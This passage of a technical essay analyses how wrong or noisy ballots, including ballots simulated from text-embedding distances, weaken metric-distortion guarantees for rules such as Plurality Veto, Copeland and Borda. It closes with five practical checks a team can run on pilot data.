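Tuning corrects the winner but hardly changes the bound, because the two distances are still almost equal while the costs differ by a factor of 5. The projection errs in the other direction, and its distances differ by a factor of 13. Its row is approximate because the published cosine of 0.99 is rounded and the chord distance is sensitive to the next digit. A large 3κ therefore means only that the theorem cannot rule out a win by the wrong statement.

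### Counting wrong ballots

If real costs are distances, we can ignore the sizes of the encoder's distances and count the ballots it gets wrong. Suppose a share η of the simulated ballots contradict the voters' real costs. Each voter appears twice in the pairs that Plurality Veto forms, once as v and once as u, so a wrong ballot affects at most two pairs. The proof's inequality δ(v,w) ≤ δ(v,b) + 2δ(u,b) still holds for the other pairs.

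For a spoiled pair, the triangle inequality gives δ(v,w) ≤ δ(v,b) + D, where D is the distance between w and b. The intact pairs limit D, because in each of them D ≤ δ(v,w) + δ(v,b) ≤ 2δ(v,b) + 2δ(u,b). Averaging this over the intact pairs and adding up all the voters' costs gives

SC(w) ≤ [3 + 8η/(1 − 2η)] × SC(b).

This is the formula of Anagnostides and colleagues for absent voters with 2η in place of the absent share, so one wrong ballot weakens the bound as much as two missing ones. The factor is 4 when a tenth of the ballots are wrong and 7 when a quarter are, and there is no bound when half are wrong.

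The formula is exact even with two statements. Suppose statements A and B are one unit apart, 40 of 100 residents are midway between them and rank A first, and the other 60 are at B. If software gets ten of those 60 residents' rankings wrong, the vote is tied. If A then wins, the residents' total distance from the winner is 40 × 1/2 + 60 = 80, compared with 20 if B wins.

If two-statement ballots had the average error rates that Blair and colleagues found, the factor would be about 12 for the original sentence-T5-XL, 10 for the tuned version and 6 for the projection. Longer ballots contain more errors, but many of them don't affect the bound, because the proof uses only two comparisons from each pair of voters. All these factors assume the worst case, in which every error favors the wrong statement.

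### When people's own ballots are noisy

People also make mistakes when they rank statements, but their mistakes may be closer to random. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that the probability of ranking A above B depends on the ratio of the voter's distances to them. In their main example,

probability that v ranks A above B = d(v,B)^θ / (d(v,A)^θ + d(v,B)^θ),

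where a larger θ means less noise. A voter at distance 1 from A and 2 from B ranks A first with probability 80% for θ = 2 and 94% for θ = 4. Distances of 10 and 20 give the same probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model used for training embeddings, by contrast, doubling all the distances would make voters surer. A full ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, in which the voter draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to 1/d^θ, then draws the second from the remaining statements in the same way, and so on.

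Noise can improve the guarantee. Without it, in the worst case, half of the voters are midway between A and B and all of them choose A. With noise, a voter midway chooses A only half the time, so a tie requires voters who are closer to A. For θ = 2, the worst case has 59% of the voters 0.71 of the way from B to A and the other 41% at B. Each voter in the first group chooses A with probability 85%. The average distance is then 0.59 to A and 0.41 to B, a ratio of 1.41 instead of 3. For θ = 4, the worst ratio is 1.84, and it approaches 3 as the noise disappears.

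With more statements, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. The table gives the factors for a very large electorate and m statements.

| Rule | Without noise | With noise, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland's rule | 5 | at most 2 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | grows at least in proportion to m^(1/3) |
| Random Dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Borda count | 2m − 1 | bounded for every m |
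| Plurality | 2m − 1 | grows in proportion to m |

Plurality Veto loses its advantage because it relies on first and last places, which are unreliable on a long ballot. Suppose there are 607 statements, as in Bowling Green. The best statement, B, is at distance 1 from the other 606, which all sit at one point. Suppose also that 12% of the voters are at that point and 88% are at distance 0.12 from B. Each voter near B prefers it to any particular rival with probability 98%, but ranks it first among all 607 with probability only 8%. B therefore receives about 7% of the first places, while at least 12% of the voters rank it last. Their vetoes remove all of B's points, and the winner's total distance from the voters is 3.5 times B's. Copeland's rule elects B, since B beats every rival by about 87% to 13%.

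A shortlist is unlikely to have that many equally distant rivals, and with two statements Plurality Veto is majority rule. Copeland's bound is also loose when there is little noise. It is 3.4 for θ = 4 and approaches 9 as θ grows, although the rule's factor without noise is 5. Still, the rule with the best guarantee without noise may be a poor choice for a long ballot filled in by people.

These results assume that voters err independently. That assumption fails when many residents misread a sentence in the same way. It routinely fails with encoders, because each statement has only one embedding and any error in it affects every ballot. In the "legal" and "illegal" example, all the ballots are wrong for the same reason, so adding voters does not help.

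### The same question for utilities

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, study noisy rankings without a metric. Each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every statement, and the chance of ranking one above another depends on the difference in utility multiplied by β, so a larger β means less noise. They prove that the best statement's welfare is at most

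β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the welfare of the winner under either Copeland's rule or the Borda count, for any number of statements. This is 3.3 for β = 3 and 10.0 for β = 10. The guarantee worsens as people vote more accurately because noise makes the margin of victory informative. A slight preference produces a nearly even vote and a strong one a lopsided vote, whereas without noise both look the same.

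Plurality Veto has a proven lower bound of β ln(m)/6 when m is at least 10 and β lies in a certain range. With m = 607 statements and β = 10, this bound is 10.7, barely above the upper bound for the other two rules. So the case against Plurality Veto is weaker here than in the metric model, at least for realistic numbers of statements.

In Alipour and Goyal's model, voters compare utilities by their difference, while distortion compares totals by their ratio, which they acknowledge is a weakness. With β = 3, if one statement is worth 0.1 to everyone and another 0.01, the second gets 43% of the votes despite having a tenth of the welfare. The metric model avoids this because voters respond to ratios, but Alipour and Goyal cite Stokes's objection, made more than sixty years ago, that spatial models fail to describe real electorates.

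### Checks on a team's own data

A team that wants to use embedding distances in a vote can run five checks on a pilot group. The first check requires people's ratings of the statements, and the last requires their rankings.

1. Look for four-point violations in the ratings. The scale should have a meaningful zero, such as "I would sign this as it stands". For every two voters and two statements, divide the left side of the inequality by the right. If the largest result is ρ, people's own ballots guarantee a factor of 3ρ, or 3 if ρ is below 1. One careless rating can determine ρ, so the team should also count the violations and ask some people to rate twice. Frequent violations that persist mean that the metric model does not fit these voters, and a better encoder cannot change that. The same ratings give each statement's real total cost, so the team can also compute how far the simulated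 winner is from the best statement in the pilot.

2. Measure triplet accuracy on natural and hard triplets. Natural accuracy near 50% means that the simulated ballots are close to guesses. For hard triplets, Blair and colleagues rewrote up to 100 anchor texts per dataset. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and someone should check that the rewrites really keep or reverse the stance. A low score matters most when the candidates are versions of one draft, and a high one doesn't show that the ballots are right.

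3. Divide the largest distance between a voter and a statement by the smallest. If the result R is at most 3, the bound of 3κ excludes nothing, because every statement's real social cost is at most κR times the lowest. A result above 3 makes the bound potentially informative but says nothing about whether the distances are right.

4. Repeat the simulated vote with several dissimilar encoders and with changed voter texts, for example paraphrases or versions with one sentence removed. If the winner changes, the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the voters' opinions. If it stays the same, the team can test for an error that the encoders share by adding a negated copy of the winner to the ballot. If most simulated ballots rank that copy second, the winner probably owes its position to its topic or wording.

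5. Ask a random sample of voters to rank the statements themselves. If 20 of 100 people disagree with the software's order of two finalists, η is about 0.2 and the factor is 5.7, or 8.1 at the upper end of the margin of error. This assumes that their real costs are distances. If the sample elects a different statement, the team should trust the sample.

The last check can also replace the simulated vote. To achieve a factor of 3 + t, Anagnostides and colleagues need a random sample of voters that grows in proportion to m/t², so halving the permitted excess t quadruples the sample size. A sampled version of Copeland's rule achieves 5 + t, and the number of voters it needs grows only with the logarithm of m.

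People in the sample should rank a shortlist completely instead of naming a few favourites from a long list. If each person ranks only their top k of m statements, the best guarantee Anagnostides and colleagues prove is 6m/k + 1, which is 31 for the top ten of fifty. Complete rankings of a shortlist keep the factor of 3 relative to the best statement on that shortlist.

A team with real rankings can also use linear programming to compute the worst-case ratio for its own ballots, although this too assumes that the voters' costs are distances. When Anagnostides and colleagues did so for the Eurovision finals of 2004 to 2008, the ratio for the winning song was between 1.18 and 1.41 each year.
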